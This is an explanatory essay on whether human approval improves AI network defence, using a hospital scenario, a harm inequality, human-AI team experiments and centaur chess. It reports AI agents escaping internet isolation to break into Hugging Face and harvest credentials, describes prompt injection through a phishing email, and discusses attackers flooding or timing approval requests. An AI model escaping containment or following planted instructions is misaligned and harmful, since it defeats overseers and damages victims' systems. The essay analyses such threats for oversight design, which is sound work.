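# Does keeping humans in the loop still help when AI systems fight AI systems?

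## What a human in the loop is supposed to do

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before it can take a given action. Governments and companies often use this arrangement to reassure people that humans will still make the decisions that matter, however capable military and security AI becomes. That reassurance is harder to rely on when the software is fighting other software. A person checking a defending AI system may catch its mistakes, but may also overrule it when it is right or take so long that the attack succeeds.

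Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to defend its network. The system reports that an intruder, itself an AI agent, is collecting passwords on a server, and proposes to cut that server off. A member of the security staff has to approve or reject the proposal. If the alarm is right, cutting the server off keeps the intruder away from the rest of the hospital. If the system has mistaken an unusual backup for an attack, the wards needlessly lose access to their medication records. Any intruder can keep working while the person investigates.

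### In, on and out of the loop

The person in this example is in the loop because the system cannot cut off the server until someone approves. If the system acted by itself while someone watched and could stop it, that person would be on the loop. If the action were over before anyone could intervene, people would be out of the loop.

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) found that engineers were sorting control systems by whether they had "a human in the loop" as early as 1965, and takes the threefold version from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reserved "out of the loop" for robots that act without any human input or interaction. A stricter definition based on reaction time is more useful for fast fights. Under this definition, someone watching a screen who cannot react before an action is complete is out of the loop for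 that action, regardless of their official role.

One machine can combine all three arrangements. The pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter is in the loop when deciding whether to launch an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The missile then finds the target with its own radar and calculates its own path, with people out of the loop. *Principles into Practice* uses the AMRAAM to show that the label depends on where one draws the loop. During a catapult launch from a carrier, the pilot is on the loop. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that pilots keep their hands off the stick then, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to watch the sequence closely, and they remain responsible for the aircraft.

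DiNapoli would abandon the terms because their meaning depends on where the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Applying the label to each action instead of a whole system removes most of the ambiguity. The hospital's software might block a suspicious internet address before anyone could react, lock a staff account while an analyst watches, and wait for approval before it acts on the medication server.

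DiNapoli also complains that the term "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, and this complaint is harder to answer. An analyst who studies the evidence and one who clicks "yes" without reading it are both in the loop, because the term specifies the person's position in the process but not what they are supposed to do there.

### Five jobs

Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to accomplish, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The article lists nine possible roles, including correcting the system, taking over when it fails, giving reasons for its decisions, taking the blame, slowing it down and preserving a human job. For a defending AI system, five roles matter most.

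The most familiar is catching errors. The system has misread the backup as an attack, and the analyst notices.

The human should also supply context that the machine lacks. The alarm may be correct, but cutting off the server may still be wrong because a surgical team is relying on it for the next twenty minutes. The analyst can catch this only with information the system doesn't have, for instance from phoning the ward. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that human oversight of military systems is plausible when people have independent inputs, but may be illusory when they have only the machine's inputs.

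People also set the goals. Someone has to decide that the hospital should accept losing some data rather than interrupt patient care, and can do so months before any attack. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe human authority moving earlier as military systems become more autonomous, from the moment of action towards design, programming and authorisation. They worry that this shift makes it less clear who is answerable for what.

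Bearing responsibility is another separate job, and a person can do it even while getting the decision wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, so everyone knew who had to answer for the shooting.

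Finally, people may need to be able to stop the system altogether. The hospital's managers might want to switch off the defending AI because it has started behaving strangely or because they no longer trust its supplier.

Only the first two of these jobs, catching errors and supplying context, rest on a testable claim about performance, which is that the hospital will suffer less harm with the analyst than without. Goals, responsibility and the power to stop are matters of authority, meaning who may decide, who must answer for the outcome and who can call a halt. A well-timed stop can also prevent a disaster, but the case for having a stop does not depend on how often that happens. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a regulator may want a human in the loop for the sake of other values, regardless of performance or even at its expense.

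Arguments about keeping humans in the loop often confuse whether human review improves decisions with whether people should control those decisions and answer for them. Even if reviewers made a defence worse, people might still need to be able to shut it down. A hospital's duty to answer for its decisions doesn't mean that a tired analyst improves them. An organisation can also assign blame to someone without giving them real control, which serves neither purpose.

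### Testing the performance claim

To test whether a person strengthens a defence, one has to compare the machine alone with the machine and person together, against the same opponent and in the same time. The person helps if their corrections prevent more harm than their mistaken overrides and delays cause.

It is easy to leave out the comparison with the machine working alone. A trial in which analysts do better with an AI assistant than without one measures the value of the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would have done even better without the analysts. The time limit matters just as much, because a reviewer who finds most errors in an hour may find very few in thirty seconds, and the hospital may not be able to wait an hour.

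Michigan's unemployment agency accidentally produced a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human review. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite an audit that found 93 percent of these determinations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were wrong. That looks like a large improvement, although many people were still falsely accused. The figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they describe different sets of cases and count only accusations, so they don't show how many real frauds the reviewers missed. The reviewers also didn't have to keep pace with an opponent.

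Famous rescues are even weaker evidence. The usual model for a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses Petrov alongside an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of AI, and military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered.

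Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. That may be right, but CNN's account doesn't make clear how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake was found. One person's good call and another's bad one also can't establish how often people improve on the machine. That would require information about all the warnings, including the correct ones that people doubted.

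### What an opponent adds

Many of the best-known failures of human supervision happened without an enemy. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff uncovered the reactor core partly because an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open. A hostile AI system can cause that kind of error deliberately, and if that fails, it can try something else.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026. The company hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the agents got in through a malicious dataset. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring flagged the compromise, and its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

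The intruders were OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the wider internet. According to Fortune (2026), they got online by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a software-package service made by JFrog. They set up a base for the main attack through an entry point that a customer of the hosting platform Modal had left unsecured. They reached Hugging Face through these two other companies' products, and a defender who monitors only its own entry points will not see such an attack coming.

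The attackers also determine how quickly people must respond, so a network defender can't leave a difficult case until Monday as a benefits office can. Hugging Face used more AI in its defence, but one of its changes after the attack was to make sure that a serious warning reaches a human responder sooner, within minutes on any day of the week.

Another task is to find the weakest part of the defence, which may be the AI itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email. An AI agent that monitors the inbox reads them and downloads malware. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that enemies can exploit a military's reliance on autonomy through poisoned data,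 deceptive inputs and electronic warfare.

In the hospital, an intruder might learn what activity makes the defending AI cut off a server, then imitate it on the medication server so that the AI tries to cut that off. An analyst who knew the wards might refuse the request. But an intruder that knew an analyst had to approve everything could attack the approval step too, by striking when the fewest staff were awake or burying the one request that mattered under hundreds of false ones.

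### Fiction or last safeguard

By 2026, people who had thought hard about human review had reached opposite conclusions. One group holds that it has become a handicap and often exists in name only. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe a situation and propose a response to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. On this view, an adversary that removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude.

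According to the piece, reviewers who redo the AI's work defeat much of the purpose of using AI. If they don't redo it, they cannot know whether its reasoning was sound, and under pressure they end up approving whatever it proposes, which delays the defence without making it safer. In one of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes for engineers in China who maintained government cloud systems. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

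This describes well how review can fail, but it does not measure how often it does. The Cipher Brief piece also concedes that reviewers still catch errors in some work, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising, and it would keep them there. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, similarly argues that network defenders cannot respond effectively if they depend entirely on human-scale review. Nichols runs the security business at Elastic, a software company with an interest in selling the alternative.

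The opposing group regards human control as the last safeguard against systems that nobody can yet predict well. The Five Eyes guidance, as ASIS International quotes it, places human oversight among the "essential prerequisites" for using AI agents, because the risks become harder to foresee and contain as the agents gain authority. In separate advice in July 2026 on AI agents in cyber security, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Annett and Giordano add that a system left without outside checks can start to confirm its own assumptions, so that commanders act on a picture that is coherent and wrong. They call human engagement "the decisive variable". (Their essay also says that US policy requires human involvement in every engagement, but a human in the loop for every action has never been Defense Department policy, as Providence's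 *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out.)

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* argues that the human role should be a core design principle, not a constraint left over from older technology. Ramos reaches a similar view from experience. AI might have prevented the mistake in Afghanistan by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, in Ramos's view, but a machine should not make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and a child by the road may be playing or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where conditions are less confusing.

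The two groups disagree about the facts as well as the remedy. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that people had dropped out of AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that on-the-loop supervision decays into rubber-stamping, and counts this among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, doubts that AI has created a new race. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), he argues that self-spreading attacks have been common since the Morris worm of 1988, that "machine speed" is a marketing phrase, and that preventing even the fastest attacks does not require AI. If he is right, a hospital might do better to secure the server beforehand than to argue about who should approve disconnecting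 it.

Some servers will still be exposed, and the disagreement over those is narrower than the slogans suggest. The Cipher Brief calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and the Australian agency reserves approval for actions with a high impact. Both would probably let software block a suspicious address by itself. Disconnecting the medication server is harder to classify. Someone can easily reconnect it in the morning, but the effect on a patient who needed the right dose at four o'clock may be irreversible.

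## When a person's check improves a stronger machine

The AI defending the hospital may well be better at the job than the analyst who approves its actions. The analyst can still improve on the AI's decisions by catching some of its mistakes. Whether the analyst's check helps depends on a few quantities that we can write down and, at least in principle, measure.

### The arithmetic of review

The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its proposed actions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong actions that the person corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the machine's right actions that the person wrongly blocks or replaces. L1 is the loss from a machine error that nobody corrects, L2 is the loss from a wrong override, and D is the average cost of waiting for the review. Review reduces harm only if

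e × c × L1 > (1 − e) × f × L2 + D

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the harm the person adds through wrong overrides and delay.

Suppose the analyst catches 40 percent of the machine's wrong actions and blocks 5 percent of its right ones, that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and that waiting does no harm. If the machine is wrong in 20 of every 100 proposals, the analyst corrects 8 of those and wrongly blocks 4 of the 80 right ones, so bad outcomes fall from 20 to 16. If a better machine is wrong in only 5 of every 100, the same analyst corrects 2 errors but wrongly blocks 4.75 right actions, so bad outcomes rise from 5 to 7.75. At these rates, review reduces bad outcomes only when the machine's error rate is above about 11 percent.

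But review does help the better machine if an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override. The two corrected errors then count as 20, against the same 4.75 lost to wrong overrides, and review helps as long as the machine's error rate stays above about 1.2 percent.

| Machine errors per 100 actions | Cost of an uncorrected error | Cost of a wrong override | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net effect |
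|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 less harm |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.75 | 2.75 more harm |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 4.75 | 15.25 less harm |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 32 more harm |

The last row shows that high stakes alone are not a reason to require a person's approval, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. If wrongly disconnecting the medication server could kill a patient, while wrongly refusing to disconnect it would let the intruder steal some passwords, the hospital should want the analyst to check the decision. But if a refusal could let the intruder encrypt every record in the building, the analyst's check may do far more harm than good, even with the weaker machine.

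Reviewing an action delays it, even if the analyst then approves it. In the third row, review saves 15.25 units per 100 actions, so the benefit would disappear if delay caused an average of a little over 0.15 units of harm per action. In a real attack, that harm depends on how fast the attacker moves.

The inequality also covers only errors that reach the analyst. If the AI overlooks an intruder, it proposes nothing for the analyst to approve or reject, so the approval step's catch rate for such omissions is zero unless the analyst also monitors the network some other way.

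### Why different mistakes matter more than skill

The inequality does not include the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose two analysts check an AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases. The first is also right in 95, but sees the same alerts on the same screen as the AI and so gets the same five cases wrong, correcting nothing. The second would get only 70 right working alone, but runs the hospital's backups and can see that two of the AI's five errors are backups mistaken for attacks. By overriding the AI only on those two and accepting its other answers, the second analyst cuts the errors from five to three.

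The second analyst has to stay out of the rest, because overruling the AI at every disagreement would bring the result close to the analyst's own 70 percent. A reviewer is therefore useful only if they make different mistakes from the machine and have some way to tell which disagreements are worth pressing.

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team loss smaller than both the human's loss and the AI's. They point out that one can calculate this only once the right answers are known, and that the usual measure ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent to get it. A hospital could achieve complementarity on accuracy and still fail to stop the intruder because the analyst took too long.

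The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. But a hospital analyst sees the AI's proposal before deciding, rather than submitting an independent opinion to be averaged with it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, but that little is known about when they arise among people who interact with the AI's output.

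### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They compared the team with whichever had done better alone.

On average, teams of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of results. The teams did much better than people alone, at +0.64, and a trial that didn't test the AI alone would show only this gain.

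The average combines cases where people were better than the AI, and the team beat both (+0.46), with cases where the AI was better, and the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one experiment that used the same procedure on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

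Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why average skill matters even though the bird-watchers helped by knowing which disagreements to press. If it is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants a person to supervise a system that already outperforms them.

Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the average effect was negative (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was positive (+0.19), but that average rested on only 34 measurements and could have been zero. Approving or rejecting a disconnection is a decision task. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input, much as the hospital's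 analyst does. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average.

These results apply less directly to a hospital's choice than they seem to. Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious and ignores the time taken. Vaccaro and colleagues say that where rare errors have extremely serious consequences, as in the third row of the table, people may be worth keeping for those errors alone, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The results also varied enormously between experiments. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" and found that the term covered five quite different arrangements, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

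The loss may also have varied over time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its 2022–23 studies. Nearly all of these experiments also used systems far weaker than today's.

A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), updates itself as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 measurements, and teams still beat people working alone, by 0.53. Most of the measurements still lacked a score for the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether a team did worse than its better member. In the 171 that had one, teams did worse by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it doesn't show that teams have got worse, but the loss hasn't gone away with newer AI.

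*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes the more common comparison, between people working with and without AI. People checking court cases in which the defendant had not responded were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant, and 24 to 34 percent faster. That helps a court that must have a person decide.

Berger and colleagues offer the most hopeful reading of the older evidence. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the teams did clearly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.31). When people received both, the estimate was positive (+0.30), although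 the range of plausible values included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

Feedback may be what matters, but it is hard to get in network defence. If an analyst refuses to disconnect a server and nothing happens that night, the alarm may have been false, or the intruder may be waiting. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

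### Why reviewers miss errors

In practice, the catch rate depends on the machine, the workload and what the analyst can see, although it was a fixed trait of the analyst in the worked example.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, makes people catch fewer of its errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and air defence, and concluded that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make crucial and obvious errors. The opposite bias, algorithm aversion, makes people reluctant to follow a machine even when they have good reason to, so they override it more often when it is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified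 the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The catch rate therefore tends to fall as the machine improves, but the table held it at 40 percent when the error rate dropped from 20 percent to 5. If the catch rate fell below 9.5 percent, review would do more harm than good even in the third row, where an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a wrong override.

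Vigilance can easily slip when errors are rare. An analyst who checks 50 proposals a day from a machine that is wrong once in a hundred will see an error about every other day. For all the other proposals, a careful investigation leads to the same approval as a careless click. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The two problems can evidently occur together, which is the worst combination for the inequality, because reduced effort lowers the catch rate and giving the AI too little weight raises false overrides.

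*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around AI agents, warns that human review gets worse when approval requests come too often or leave too little time. An analyst who spends years approving the AI's investigations may also forget how to conduct one. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, lists cumulative deskilling among the reasons human-AI teams fail at decisions, but the size of the effect in security work is an open question.

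An analyst may also see only what the machine shows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent writing software. They were confident in the results but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. An analyst at the hospital would make the same mistake by confirming that the server is sending a lot of data, which the AI has already reported, without asking whether a backup was due.

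This dependence is widespread. The same paper cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. In one comparison, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 percent of cases to reach the same reliability.

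### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these tendencies in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten scored rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

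After participants gave their first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

People with a moderate knowledge of AI switched to the AI's answer most often, in 25 percent of rounds, compared with about 20 percent for those who knew the least and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice was often right.

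Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and measured mistakes directly. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to check the advice, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The cadets also considered the adviser's record. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two.

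Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were much better at the task to start with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the other group. The analysis adjusts for this, but the two groups also took the test three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

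The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials but rejected right advice in 44.4 percent. For the civilians, the figures were 9.0 and 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the rejection rates are probably inflated, because they are based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds where the advice merely confirmed a correct first answer and participants had nothing to change. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice made them better at accepting good advice.

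A larger obstacle to applying these numbers to a strong defending AI is that the advice was wrong about half the time, because the researchers chose at random whether it was right. Someone reviewing a system that is wrong once in a hundred times has far more reason to trust it and, if the research on consistently accurate aids is right, will catch a smaller share of its errors than the cadets did.

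### Raising the catch rate by design

If people defer too easily, one remedy is to make them consider that the machine might be wrong. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people recruited online. The participants answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75 percent of them right. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers, and then everyone could question it freely.

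The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, as intended, but did not improve accuracy overall. This result is common because a small loss on the questions a model gets right can cancel a larger gain on those it gets wrong. If the model is right three times in four, losing one percentage point of accuracy on the questions it got right cancels a gain of three points on the rest. The more accurate the model, the larger the gain needed to offset the same loss.

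In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people alone. Those participants probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. The hospital's analyst may keep it for longer, because a model can't learn from training data that a surgical team needs the server tonight.

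Another approach is to show people the machine's evidence but hide its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people checking factual claims about which the AI was unsure. The kinds of assistance that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, except for showing only the evidence along with search results. That raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5 to 64.0 percent, a difference that could be chance. The design therefore let people benefit from the AI's work without being misled by its verdict, but it did not clearly help them catch its errors.

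*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right but made no significant difference on those it got wrong. Participants who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

That is a problem for the popular policy of letting the machine handle the cases it is sure of and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Agarwal and colleagues found that this policy worked best in their experiment, and they favour showing the person the AI's full prediction. Their participants used the AI too little, whereas those in the other two studies were too easily swayed by it, so how much to show may depend on which mistake the reviewers tend to make. Defenders have another reason for caution, because attackers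 will try to make the machine confidently wrong, and those cases would never reach a person.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that training an AI specifically to be right where people are weak can backfire. Such an AI tends to contradict people on cases where they feel sure of themselves, so they lose trust in it and then ignore it on the cases where they need it. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and another trained to be accurate where they are not. In tests based on simulations and recorded human judgements, this made the modelled teams up to 9 percent more accurate than a standard AI did. But in a hospital under attack, the system would deliberately agree with a confident analyst who might be wrong, and an intruder could do a lot of damage in those cases.

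An organisation can test whether its reviewers are catching anything, whichever design it picks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, recommends planting known faults in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find. It also recommends that reviewers practise without the machine, record their own judgement before seeing its recommendation, and have more time than a competent person needs. Its simplest test is whether an operator ever overrides a machine that is known to make errors, because one who never does is not reviewing its output.

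Planted faults measure only the catch rate, so an analyst could score perfectly by blocking everything. The hospital would also need to plant correct proposals that look odd, such as a disconnection at an inconvenient hour to stop a real intruder, and count how many the analyst refuses.

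## The rise and decline of centaur chess

Unlike most experiments on people working with AI, competitive chess has an opponent and a time limit, and every game produces a score. For about twenty years, players have entered tournaments as centaurs, teams in which a person consults chess engines (programs that analyse positions and recommend moves) and then chooses the move. Some of those tournaments also admitted engines playing alone, so their results can be used to compare engines on their own with engines under a person's control.

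People who expect human-machine teams to last cite the early tournaments, which centaurs mostly won, while those who expect humans to become redundant cite the centaurs' later decline.

### Two amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, proposed computer-assisted chess after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He tried it in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and their six games ended in a 3–3 tie. Because both players used the same engine, the match couldn't show whether two of the world's best players improved on the engine's play.

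Freestyle tournaments later opened the format to anyone, with any help they liked. The first with a large prize fund took place online in June 2005. The entrants included grandmasters with computers and Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine from the United Arab Emirates. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their US ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, around 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. A player that far behind almost never wins unaided. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a second strong player helping him, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly on their team, which he denied.

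The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each important decision they made a shortlist, usually of three moves or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or from moves the engines agreed on. They each analysed different moves, and when one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had also studied how each engine judged particular kinds of position, and they tried to spot what the engines missed because of the "horizon effect", in which an engine overlooks a consequence just beyond the number of moves it calculates ahead.

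The amateurs did much of their work before the games. In the third game of the final, the only decisive one, they played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games. At move 16 they made a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game, in a position that was fine for Dobrov according to opening manuals. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov was already using up his time. At move 23 they rejected nearly every engine's top-rated move and played a queen move that made it harder for Dobrov to advance his central pawns. Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better four moves later, but the amateurs won.

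One game can't show that their queen move was better than the engines' choice. Cramton and Stephen also admitted they struggled in very complicated positions, which they didn't have time to solve. In one game they had an opponent in trouble, but they argued about what to do and lost the advantage.

Kasparov famously concluded from their win that a weak player with a machine and a good process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. The final is direct evidence for the second comparison, because both sides were centaurs and the weaker players won, though it was a short match settled by one game. The evidence for the first is more mixed, because Hydra failed in 2005 but won the second tournament, in 2006, under the name Zorchamp.

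### What the person added

Seven more tournaments in the same series followed between 2005 and 2008. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who has run many freestyle events, reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs did better overall in these tournaments than engines alone, but that engines held them to many draws, especially when the engine played white and so moved first (Nickel, 2014).

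Opening choice was a large part of the centaurs' advantage. They could steer a game towards positions that engines handled badly, or towards known weaknesses in an opponent's engine. They did better in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone, than in open tournaments that announced pairings at short notice. Nickel attributes this to preparation, since a centaur who knew the next opponent in advance could do much of the useful thinking before the clock started.

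During the game, the person could arbitrate between engines. Players often ran several, because one calculated more deeply and another was more reliable in quiet positions or endgames. When the engines disagreed, the person knew which positions to examine more closely. Here too, different mistakes mattered more than overall skill, but they came from different engines, and the person contributed by noticing the disagreement.

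The person also directed the analysis. An engine can divide its effort among several candidate moves or concentrate on one, and a good centaur knew when to switch. When an engine rated two moves as equal, the person could choose the one with better long-term prospects. The person could also save time on routine moves for the critical ones.

Centaurs lost time operating their engines, and they misread or mistyped things. An engine playing alone had no such delays and kept calculating during the opponent's turn, so it could answer an expected move at once. Its analysis also ran without interruption, and Nickel notes that this sometimes let engines find key moves that centaurs had underestimated or overlooked.

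A game from 2014 shows how much a human's contribution could depend on how he used his engines. Erdogan Günes had a winning attack that started with a queen check, but several engines evaluated the position as a draw whether he gave the check or played a quieter rook move. He chose the rook move, which led to an equal endgame. Nickel thinks he trusted the engines too much. The winning line gave up a rook for an advantage that appeared only about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the right move, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to show the first sign that it might be better. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his decision. He could have improved on the engines' first evaluation, and won, by having the right engine analyse the right move for long enough.

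### A lead of about 40 points

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005–08 and 849 by engines playing alone in the same period. One measure was how often a player's move matched Stockfish's. Another was the average error, meaning how much worse a player's moves were on average than the best ones, by Stockfish's evaluation.

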